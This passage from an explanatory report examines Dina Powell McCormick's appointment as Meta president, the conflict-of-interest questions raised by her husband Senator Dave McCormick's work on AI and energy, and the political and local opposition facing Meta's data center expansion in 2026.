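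Access to Trump will also help Meta less as his power declines. The Journal's profile contrasts Powell McCormick's success with him with the wariness of AI in Congress, following an election in which his party did badly. Trump's term ends in January 2029, but Meta's guarantee on the El Paso campus will run into the 2040s, so for most of that time Meta will depend on politicians who don't owe her anything for the year she worked in his White House.

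## Does marriage to a senator create a conflict of interest?

Powell McCormick's husband, Dave McCormick, has been a Republican senator from Pennsylvania since January 2025. He writes and votes on laws about AI and energy, and Meta pays his wife mostly in its own shares. That is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense. It probably doesn't break the Senate's rules, which set a much narrower test. Some of the positions he took in 2026 would hurt Meta.

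### What McCormick and Meta said

On the day of the announcement, Senator McCormick wrote on X that he was "incredibly proud" of his wife. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked his office how he would handle potential conflicts of interest, a spokesperson replied that he would "continue to comply with all U.S. Senate ethics rules". The Pittsburgh news site TribLive got much the same answer, as Troy (2026) reported in *Dina Powell McCormick, wife of U.S. Sen. Dave McCormick, named Meta president*. His office did not promise in either reply that he would recuse himself from decisions that affect Meta or sell any shares.

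Meta did not immediately respond to Troy. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the appointment stated that Powell McCormick had no material interest in any transaction the company had to disclose. The disclosure rule covers business deals between a company and its executives or their relatives, not a husband's votes in Congress, so Meta had no duty to mention such votes.

McCormick doesn't seem to have gone further since. On 29 July 2026 he gave a long speech on AI at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Senator Dave McCormick's office (2026) published the prepared text as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership*. It mentions his wife once, as co-host of a summit, and doesn't mention Meta. City & State, a magazine about Pennsylvania politics, interviewed him about data centers that summer and didn't ask about his wife's job.

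### What the Senate requires

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires senators to file a yearly report on their finances, but it requires little detail about a spouse's. If a spouse has a salary, the senator names the employer and reports only that it paid more than $1,000. If the spouse alone owns an asset, the highest value band is "over $1,000,000".

In *Annual Report for Calendar 2024*, McCormick (2025) listed his wife's pay from Goldman Sachs, BDT & MSD and Exxon Mobil only as more than $1,000 each. He listed her Goldman restricted stock units as worth over $1 million, which could mean $2 million or $200 million. His first report to cover her salary as president of Meta is due in May 2027. Meta's own filings will give much more detail about what she earns.

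Senators must also report a spouse's stock trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days, under a 2012 law called the STOCK Act. McCormick disclosed a sale of $1 million to $5 million of Goldman stock in February 2025 and later the sale of his wife's remaining Goldman shares, according to Webull. If she sells Meta shares on the market, he will have to report that too.

The main Senate rule against using the office for private gain is paragraph 4 of Rule XXXVII. It forbids a senator to introduce or help pass a bill if a principal purpose is to further only his own financial interest or that of his immediate family. The ban also covers bills that serve only a "limited class" of people or companies, if the senator, his family or a company they control belongs to that class.

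This rule is very hard to break. If Senator McCormick sponsored a bill to speed up permits for every data center in the country, Meta would gain, but so would its competitors, so the bill clearly wouldn't break the rule. A tax break for Meta alone would come much closer to a violation. Even then, McCormick could argue that nearly all the benefit went to other shareholders and that his wife doesn't control the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls it, with 60.8% of the votes in April 2026, according to Meta.

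The rules are stricter for earmarks, which are spending items that a senator requests for a named recipient. Rule XLIV requires the senator to certify that neither he nor his immediate family has a financial interest in them. McCormick (2026) signed this certification for his requests in one of the spending bills for 2027 and added that none of the recipients was a for-profit company. The Senate does not require a similar certification when he introduces an ordinary bill.

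The Senate does not require McCormick to recuse himself from matters involving Meta, though Rule XII lets a senator decline to vote if he believes he has a conflict. Officials in the executive branch face a criminal law that bars them from working on particular matters in which a spouse has a financial interest. If McCormick worked at the Federal Trade Commission, he could not work on its case against Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp, but as a senator he can question the commissioners about it at a hearing.

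### Is she a lobbyist?

The Senate places tighter restrictions on senators' spouses who are registered lobbyists. A senator must forbid staff to have lobbying contacts with such a spouse. The spouse also generally may not lobby anyone else in the Senate, unless she was registered at least a year before the senator's latest election or before their marriage.

Neither Meta's filings on her appointment nor the Pennsylvania news reports that raised possible conflicts describe Powell McCormick as a registered lobbyist. She probably doesn't need to register. The law defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of her working time for that client on lobbying over three months. An executive who raises money, runs a division and sometimes calls a senator would usually fall below the 20% threshold. If she crossed it, Meta would have to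 name her in its quarterly lobbying reports.

Her new responsibility for external affairs makes the 20% limit more relevant than it was in January. But the limit is a poor measure of influence, because a short conversation with the right senator may achieve more than weeks of meetings with staff. A register also wouldn't record what a married couple discuss at home.

### Her Meta shares

Her $60 million stock grant consists of restricted stock units, which are shares that Meta has promised to deliver in installments. Executives must report each installment to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the public can follow part of her holding in detail.

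| Date in 2026 | Shares received | Kept back for tax | Shares held afterward | Approximate value of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | 2,024 | 921 | 1,361 | $0.9 million |
| 15 May | 9,635 | 4,384 | 6,612 | $4.1 million |

The February figures come from FinancialReports' *Meta Platforms, Inc. Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) and the May figures from Inside Arbitrage. The February shares must belong to an older grant, because the $60 million one only began to pay out in May. If Meta dismisses her without cause before January 2028, it must pay her in cash for the part of the older grant she would have received by then.

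Meta valued her 2025 pay as a director at $1.56 million, almost all of it in stock, but she kept far less because Meta canceled 2,037 of her restricted stock units when she resigned from the board. The February filing implies that she owned just 258 Meta shares, worth about $165,000, before that month's installment.

In March 2026 Meta also gave her stock options, according to OPI Insider (2026), a site that tracks executives' trades. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The options come in batches, one of which covers 4,803 shares. Unlike the RSUs, which she can earn just by staying at Meta, each batch becomes hers only if the company's share price rises to a set level by 14 February 2028.

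The couple therefore have a direct interest in Meta's share price. A 1% rise adds about $600,000 to a $60 million grant. A law that helps every large technology company equally would pass the Senate's test but could still make the couple richer.

### McCormick's work on AI and energy

Senator McCormick sits on the Banking Committee and its subcommittee on digital assets. In 2025 he also joined the committees on Energy and Natural Resources, Foreign Relations, and Aging. He isn't on the Commerce Committee, where most bills on AI and social media start.

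The banking seat matters to Meta because that committee handles the laws on export controls and on security reviews of foreign investment, both of which could affect any deal Meta makes in the Gulf. The Inquirer pointed to another overlap in the digital assets subcommittee, which covers stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value). Fortune had reported in 2025 that Meta might return to that business after dropping its own project, Diem, in 2022.

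Senator McCormick's best-known work on AI is the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit, held at Carnegie Mellon University in July 2025. Companies used it to announce plans to invest about $90 billion in the state, or $92 billion by his count. Trump and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both attended.

Lengyel reports in *Dina Powell McCormick wife of Sen. Dave McCormick, named Meta president* that McCormick credited his wife with organizing the summit. Joanna Doven, who runs a group promoting Pittsburgh as an AI center, told Troy that Powell McCormick was the driving force behind it. She was a Meta director at the time. The couple had thus worked together to attract AI investment half a year before Meta put her in charge of finding investment.

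This is how his main positions are likely to affect Meta:

| McCormick's position | Who else it affects | Effect on Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid Cooling for AI Act, to promote cooling that uses less energy and water | All data center owners, makers of cooling equipment | Slightly helpful |
| Unlock American Energy and Jobs Act, to speed up permits | Energy companies, builders, large users of power | Helpful |
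| Remote Access Security Act, to stop China from using advanced chips through the cloud | Mainly companies that rent out computing power | Small while Meta has little cloud business |
| Vote to remove a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | All AI companies | Unhelpful |
| Support for barring children under 16 from social media | TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube | Very harmful |
| Possible industry regulator modeled on FINRA | All leading AI companies | Unwelcome to Zuckerberg |

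None of these measures is for Meta alone. Senator Dave McCormick introduced the cooling bill on 20 November 2025 with Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, according to McCormick's office. His wife was still on Meta's board, but the bill is modest and bipartisan, so it seems unlikely to have been a favor to her.

Much more is at stake in the permitting bill. McCormick says $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment is waiting for permits. Faster approval of power plants and transmission lines would help any company that needs several gigawatts, and few need more than Meta. It could also help Exxon Mobil, where Powell McCormick was still a director in April 2026. Her seat on the oil and gas company's board is arguably as closely related to her husband's work on energy as her job at Meta is.

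In July 2025, Senator McCormick voted to remove a ban on state AI laws that Meta had reportedly lobbied for. He voted against a policy that his wife's company wanted, but this is limited evidence of his independence because the ban had already lost almost all its supporters. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The Senate didn't vote on Trump's later executive order.

The July 2026 speech is better evidence that Senator McCormick doesn't simply follow Meta. Instagram would lose some of its users under the ban he suggested on social media for children under 16. He also suggested a "FINRA-style framework" for AI, a few weeks before Zuckerberg objected to a similar plan in a phone call with Trump. McCormick accused data center developers of buying land through shell companies and hiding basic facts from local people, and said they should stop asking for tax breaks.

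Elsewhere in the speech, he was much closer to Meta's view. He called writing a comprehensive rulebook for AI a "fool's errand" and wanted any government review of new models to be "swift and light" unless they posed serious biological, cyber or nuclear risks. He named Blackstone as a developer that treats communities well. Blackstone had attended his wife's March meeting on financing Meta's data centers, but it also had large plans in Pennsylvania, which alone would give a senator from the state reason to praise it.

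Senator McCormick's three bills in the table deal with infrastructure and China, and none would do Meta much harm. He has only said he supports the positions that would hurt the company, in two cases as one of many senators. This record fits a pro-business Republican from a state with a lot of natural gas, and it would probably be the same if his wife still worked at a bank. Outsiders can't prove that, which is a common problem in judging conflicts of interest.

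### The demand that Schumer recuse himself

In 2023 several Republican groups asked Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, to stay out of AI policy because two of his daughters had worked for large technology companies. Fox News reported that one was a registered lobbyist for Amazon and the other had been a product marketing manager at Meta, though it was unclear whether she still worked there. The groups, which included the Bull Moose Project and the New York Young Republican Club, also blamed Schumer for refusing in the previous Congress to hold a vote on bills to regulate the industry.

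McCormick's family tie to Meta is closer than Schumer's. A president has far more influence over Meta than a product marketing manager, and a husband generally shares in his wife's wealth more than a father does in his adult daughter's. Anyone who thought Schumer should recuse himself should think the same of McCormick. But Schumer had much more power. He was leading the Senate's work on AI and could decide which bills reached a vote, whereas McCormick is in his first term.

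Schumer ignored the demand and published a plan for AI policy with three other senators in May 2024. But in 2014, when Comcast tried to buy Time Warner Cable and his brother was involved in the deal, he recused himself from Congress's review to avoid "any appearance of bias".

The 2014 case is the more useful model for Senator McCormick. A merger is a single matter with a clear end, so a senator can step aside without giving up much of his job. AI policy now affects energy, defense, trade and schools, and a senator who avoided all of it would leave Pennsylvania with only one senator working on some of its biggest issues. McCormick could instead promise to stay out of anything that concerns Meta alone, such as a security review of one of its investors or a hearing on its antitrust case. He hasn't offered to do this, though it would limit his work very little.

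### Two careers, one household

Jessica Ghilani, who teaches communications at the University of Pittsburgh's Greensburg campus, made the most direct criticism of the appointment. She told Troy it was "absolutely beneficial" for a company hoping to stave off regulation to have a senator's wife in a prominent job. Her point holds even if Senator McCormick never does Meta a favor, because other senators may be more willing to take a call from a colleague's wife, and some may hesitate to attack her employer.

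Ethics groups have mostly focused on stock trading. *Four senators bought AI stock while Senate considered deregulating AI*, by the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), described purchases in May 2025 by four other senators or their families. Two of the purchases took place on the day AI executives spoke to a committee on which the senators sat. CREW wants Congress to ban its members from trading stocks.

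The largest total for any of the four was at most $75,000, and Powell McCormick's grant is 800 times that. But a trading ban would do little about her shares, because Meta gives them to her as pay and she doesn't buy them. To remove the conflict, Congress would have to require spouses to sell shares like these when they receive them, or require senators to recuse themselves.

CREW and Senator Elizabeth Warren have also criticized McCormick, but over his bitcoin investments, not Meta. In April 2025, months before his wife became president of Meta, a CREW spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the investments showed Senate ethics rules "are not strong enough". NOTUS reported that the investments broke no ethics rule, but Warren still called them a conflict of interest and said that no elected official should own individual stocks and vote on laws that affect them.

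The usual reply to such criticism, that spouses have careers of their own, is strong here. Powell McCormick became a partner at Goldman Sachs in 2010, nine years before she married McCormick and well before he ran for office. Meta had good reasons to hire her that were unrelated to the Senate. A rule that made senators' spouses give up senior jobs would end careers, mostly women's, and discourage people with successful partners from running.

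But her career is less separate from his than that reply suggests. Meta first gave her a board seat three months after he entered the Senate. The couple hosted the Pittsburgh summit together, and he still presents it as a model for the country. Her right to work doesn't depend on his voting on matters that affect Meta, so she could keep the job while he abstains from some of those votes.

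## Can Meta overcome opposition to its data centers?

Meta can probably keep building data centers, but it will have to pay more for them and accept that some places will refuse them. Distrust of the industry spread through both parties in 2026. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and members of Congress want to know how much taxpayers have contributed to Meta's construction. Powell McCormick took on external affairs two weeks before the elections, so she now has to persuade communities as well as investors.

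### How a local dispute becomes expensive

A company that wants to build a data center needs the agreement of local officials, a utility and usually state regulators. Opponents can challenge a project at each stage, and even an unsuccessful challenge can cost the company money by delaying construction. If a dispute held up construction at El Paso, for example, Meta would pay much of the extra cost, not BlackRock's funds, because it agreed to cover large overruns. Any chips Meta had already bought would also lose value before they could be installed.

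Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American data center projects in the second quarter of 2025. That total overstates the damage because delayed projects may still go ahead, but investors dislike delays too.

States have also begun to restrict new data centers. In July 2026 New York, under its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, paused them for a year. Meta's largest campuses are in other states, so the pause hardly affects it directly. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that supporters of AI feared Democrats elsewhere would follow. *Trump wants communities to embrace data centers, but opposition is growing* (St. George, 2026) reported that by August more governors were moving to restrain new projects, while Trump was urging communities to welcome them for the jobs and tax revenue.

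### Who pays for the electricity?

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. A utility may build plants and power lines to serve a data center and recover part of the cost from all its customers. A data center can also buy enough electricity to push up the market price when supply is short.

The market effect has been large in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, where Meta has a major campus. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of these payments for 2025–26, more than 60% of the total, to data centers. Households and businesses across the region cover the payments, including those hundreds of miles from any data center.

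New demand doesn't always raise prices, though. A grid has large fixed costs, and selling more electricity spreads them over more units. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where demand grew faster had tended to see smaller price increases since 2019. Their data ended in 2024, before there were campuses of several gigawatts, so the finding may not hold for sites like Hyperion.

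At Hyperion, the risk to other customers depends on Meta's contract with the utility, Entergy. The three gas plants that Louisiana's regulator approved in 2025 can generate about 2.3 gigawatts and cost roughly $3.2 billion. Meta's contract lasts 15 years, but a gas plant usually runs for 30 or more. If Meta left after 15 years, Entergy would have to find another large buyer or ask its other customers to pay. Meta has since enlarged the project to 5 gigawatts, more than twice what the three plants can supply. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that the baseline budget had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion.

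Meta's main promise on power costs is a pledge that Trump arranged in March 2026. Meta and other technology companies said they would pay for the electricity and grid upgrades their data centers need. *Senators probe tech companies over data center pollution* (Wittenberg, 2026) reports that Powell McCormick spoke at a White House event on data centers and energy that month.

The pledge is voluntary, but Everett (2026) reported in *Britt* that Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, wants Congress to turn it into law. Ohio already has a similar binding rule. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has required large new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. A campus that reserves 500 megawatts and uses 300 pays for 425. Rules like this protect other customers much better than a pledge because they still apply if AI disappoints and a company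 wants to leave.

### Water and noise

Meta's data center in Newton County, Georgia, east of Atlanta, uses about 500,000 gallons of water a day, roughly 10% of the county's consumption, The New York Times reported in July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that a typical American family uses about 300 gallons a day, so the data center uses about as much as 1,700 families. A couple living about 1,000 feet away said their well began to fail after construction started. Meta commissioned a groundwater study, which concluded that the data center was unlikely to be the cause.

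Some newer cooling systems use far less water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid instead of evaporating fresh water, though it may need more electricity. In April 2026 Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, asked Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon how they used such technology in his state, which was suffering from persistent drought, according to *Wyden Demands Big Tech Execs Answer Questions About Data Centers’ Water Impact* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). His letter to Zuckerberg was fairly mild. He acknowledged that data centers matter to competitiveness and national security, and said Oregon had more than 100 of them (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026).

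Noise is a more local problem. Cooling fans run day and night, and on-site gas turbines add to the noise. How much it bothers people depends on how close they live, so a figure from one campus is a poor guide to another. Few states would refuse a project because of noise, but neighbors who can't sleep will keep objecting at zoning meetings.

### Jobs and tax revenue

Building a large data center campus employs thousands of people for a few years, but the permanent staff is much smaller. *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026) describes an October 2026 Senate report, co-authored by Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren, that accused technology companies of misleading the public about costs and benefits. Many developers refused to give investigators figures for permanent jobs. The few that did indicated about one job per megawatt, according to Tom's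 Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers*.

Meta's first promise for Louisiana was lower than that, at 500 permanent jobs for a site then planned for about 2 gigawatts, or one job for every 4 megawatts. Still, 500 steady jobs would make a real difference in Richland Parish, which has only about 20,000 residents.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024 its legislature's audit commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs a year there, mostly through construction. A typical 250,000-square-foot data center employed about 50 people once it was running, so the benefits to Virginia, though considerable, depend heavily on companies continuing to build. The state gave up $928 million in sales tax on the industry's equipment in fiscal 2023.

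Baeza Garcia reported that Meta expected its Louisiana campus to produce very large local tax revenues. Construction should raise a good deal of money for the parish, but Louisiana also exempts qualifying data center equipment from state and local sales taxes, which together average about 10%. For every $10 billion of exempt chips, the public gives up about $1 billion. This is an upper limit on the loss, because Meta might have built in another state without the exemption. Nearly every state that wants data centers offers something similar, so companies can use one state's offer to seek a better one from another.

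### What voters decided in November

*Alaska could become more unwelcoming of data centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes data centers as an issue in races and ballot measures across the country. Politicians in both parties criticized their strain on power grids, effect on bills and use of public subsidies. Republicans had the harder task because Trump was promoting the industry. In September, Everett described Republican candidates as racing to deal with voters' anger about AI's demand for power.

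The Republican defeat is weak evidence about data centers, because Trump was unpopular for many other reasons. Two weeks before the election, *Meta's Got Questions to Answer* (Rubin, 2026) cited a survey of 5,200 people in which 61% disapproved of Trump's job performance.

The ballot measures are better evidence, since people voted directly on the subject. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* reports that voters in many states considered measures against data centers and passed nearly all of them. This suggests that voters usually support such measures, though not necessarily that most want a ban, since the measures varied in severity.

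Alaska elected two Democrats who had raised concerns about the industry, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins as governor and Mary Peltola as senator. The outgoing Republican governor, Mike Dunleavy, had advertised the state's cold climate and natural gas to developers, while Kreiss-Tomkins had campaigned on a moratorium. But Brandon Boylan, a political scientist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, told Edwards that neither winner was "fundamentally opposed" to data centers and that both wanted to make sure development didn't harm Alaskans. If other newly elected Democrats think the same way, Meta can bargain with them.

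Two days after the vote, Powell McCormick offered her own evidence, saying that the unnamed governor-elect in Zimmermann's report had asked for a meeting. Her statement is plausible but proves very little. Thirty-six states elected governors on the day of the vote, and at least one winner was likely to want to talk to a company that spends $140 billion a year. The governor-elect may also have wanted to discuss tougher conditions.

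### What Congress wants to know

Lawmakers had been questioning Meta about its data centers well before the election. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, wrote to Zuckerberg about the Louisiana campus's energy use and greenhouse gas emissions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *Meta’s Richland Parish data center gets the attention of Congress*. In March 2026 he and two colleagues widened the inquiry to other companies. Almazora (2026), in *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, described another inquiry that began in September. These are the main ones from 2026:

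| Date | Lawmakers | Subject | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Three Senate Democrats | Twelve planned projects with new gas plants | Eight, including Meta |
| April | Ron Wyden | Water use in Oregon | Meta, Google, Apple, Amazon |
| September | Senate Democrats, including Warren | Savings on AI from the 2025 tax law | Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft |
| 13 October | Seven Senate Democrats | Research tax credit | Meta |
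| October | House members of both parties | Data center tax credits | Meta |

Senator Chris Van Hollen's office said in *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies* that the twelve gas-powered projects could produce over 12 billion tons of air pollutants. That can't be an annual figure, because the whole United States emits about 6 billion tons of greenhouse gases a year.

The October inquiries are the most serious for Meta because they concern its own conduct. The federal research credit lowers the income tax of companies that do research in the United States. It mainly covers researchers' wages and the materials they use up, and it normally excludes buildings and long-lasting machines. But the rules allow claims for a "pilot model", an early version built to settle technical questions about a design. According to the seven senators, who cited reporting by The New York Times, Meta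 told the tax authorities that its AI data centers were pilot models.

The research credit cut Meta's tax bill by $6.6 billion over three years, according to the senators' letter, as reported in Gioino's *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%* (2026). The yearly saving grew from $700 million in 2023 to $2 billion in 2024 and almost $4 billion in 2025. The senators argued that the claim violated "the spirit and, potentially, the letter" of the law, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions* (2026). They asked Zuckerberg to reply by Halloween. Meta counters that the facilities require real experimentation.

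The $6.6 billion is Meta's total research credit, so not all of it is a subsidy for data centers. The company employs tens of thousands of engineers, and many of their wages would qualify even without the data centers. The senators therefore asked how much of the credit came from chips, computing equipment and other data center materials.

The growth of the credit suggests the answer is a lot. It rose almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025, while Meta's reported spending on research and development rose by about half. The credit rewards increases in research spending, so it should grow faster than the spending, but hiring alone probably doesn't explain a rise that large.

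Meta's argument has some merit, because a campus with a new cooling system or network design may well be experimental, and a company can later use a pilot model commercially. The argument is harder to accept when applied to every chip in a building that Meta always intended for its ordinary business.

Meta's effective tax rate of 2% for the first nine months of 2026 is mostly separate from the dispute over its data centers. Gioino calculated that the rate would have been about 17% without an $8 billion benefit from new Treasury guidance in February on research costs from earlier years. But campaign advertisements can easily cite the 2% rate, and few viewers will ask why it was so low.

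Losing the data center part of the credit would hurt Meta but would not stop its construction, since even the full $4 billion is less than 3% of its expected capital spending for 2026. The political danger is greater because Republicans have joined the scrutiny. Wu (2026), in *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, reported that a bipartisan House group was examining the credits, and called this the latest sign of Congress responding to a voter backlash.

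### What Meta offers in return

Meta's public campaign, "The Future Is for Everyone", takes an optimistic view of AI, and a fund of the same name is part of the company's effort to convince communities that they can benefit from data centers, Allen reported. He did not give the size of the fund. Meta had already spent about $6.4 million on television commercials about its data centers in the last two months of 2025, according to The New York Times. One portrayed Altoona, Iowa, as a town that a data center had helped revive.

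A community fund can pay for things that people notice, such as school equipment or a new fire engine. It does little to address the complaint about electricity, because a grant to a school doesn't protect anyone from a higher bill. It may make people more suspicious if the money arrives just before a zoning vote. The fund will probably work best in places where residents already want the campus and are arguing about the terms.

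Training local people is a better answer to the complaint about jobs, but an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. Someone who starts one when Meta breaks ground may not qualify until after the campus has opened, and would then need another building project to work on.

Meta has also changed the people it sends to talk to politicians. *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026), which follows a report by Axios, lists seven executives whom Meta hired or promoted. Three have Democratic backgrounds: Brian Rice, Michael Hacker and Nick Schmit, a former aide to Joe Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The other four, including Josh Raffel and Patrick Trueman, have Republican backgrounds, and Powell McCormick makes five.

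That balance suited Washington better before the election than it does now. But it is sensible that Hacker and Raffel both work inside Meta Compute, because if a congressman asks who will pay for a transmission line, they can ask the people negotiating for it. Meta also spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Hutchinson reported, after large increases in both 2024 and 2025.

### 250 gigawatts and 500,000 electricians

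Powell McCormick presents building data centers as a national project. Fortune (2026) reported that she urged her audience to "bet on America" at the lunch in Washington in April. To support her case, she says the country needs 250 gigawatts of power for AI and 500,000 new electricians.

The 250-gigawatt figure may come from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2025 that he wanted the company to have that much computing capacity by 2033. The match could be a coincidence, because Altman was describing one company's ambition and Powell McCormick was talking about the needs of the whole country.

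Independent forecasts are much lower, at least for the next few years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that all American data centers, including those not used for AI, would need between 74 and 132 gigawatts by 2028. AI companies have raised their plans since then, and 250 gigawatts might be reasonable for the mid-2030s. But that is about a third of the highest demand the American grid has ever met, which may not reassure people who already worry about their electricity bills.

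Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said in 2025 that the country might have to recruit and train 500,000 electricians over ten years. Whether that is a lot depends on whether "new" electricians include replacements for those who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 800,000 jobs for electricians and expects roughly 80,000 openings a year, mostly because people retire or change occupation. At that rate, the country will need 800,000 new electricians in a decade even without a data center boom. If Powell McCormick means 500,000 on top of the current workforce, she is predicting growth of about 60%, while the bureau expects 9%.

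Either way, the number gives electricians a stronger reason to support the data centers than it gives towns. Crews often travel from one large project to the next, so a shortage raises their wages without guaranteeing work for local residents.

### Do her Republican ties still help?

The Wall Street Journal's headline for its profile of Powell McCormick ended "Just in Time for the Democratic Onslaught". The argument is that Meta chose a president who is close to Trump and married to a Republican senator, and now needs help from people who campaigned against both men's allies. Rubin, a columnist fiercely critical of Trump, wrote in October about Meta's suspension of an account belonging to the organizers of the No Kings protests, and predicted that Democrats would subpoena the company after January 2027. Democrats who suspect Meta of favoring Trump on its platforms are unlikely to give his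 former adviser the benefit of the doubt on electricity.

Others think her connections will keep their value. Jessica Ghilani, the communications scholar, criticized the appointment in January because she thought it would help Meta resist regulation. *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta* likewise presents the new leaders' contacts with the Trump administration as a way to push projects through. Even Stonelake (2026), who worked at Meta for 15 years and is suing the company, doubts in *Sweet Baby Ray's! Are the Tech Bros Cooked?* that the Democratic victory will be enough to end what she calls secret deals between technology executives and Trump.

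The second group seems right about the next two years. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so Democrats can hold hearings and make Meta look bad, but they can't easily pass a law that he opposes. His agencies will also keep deciding permits. Louisiana, where Meta is building its largest campus, has a Republican governor until at least January 2028.

Her party also matters less on this subject than on most. Britt wants to make the power pledge binding, and Powell McCormick's own husband has told developers to stop asking for tax breaks. Like the Democrats in Alaska, Republicans such as these will want proof from Meta that local people won't pay for its data centers. As a well-connected Republican, Powell McCormick can get a meeting with them, but she will need something to offer. Unlike an ordinary lobbyist, she also co-leads the organization that builds the campuses, so she can propose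 a longer power contract or a smaller tax break and then argue for it inside Meta.
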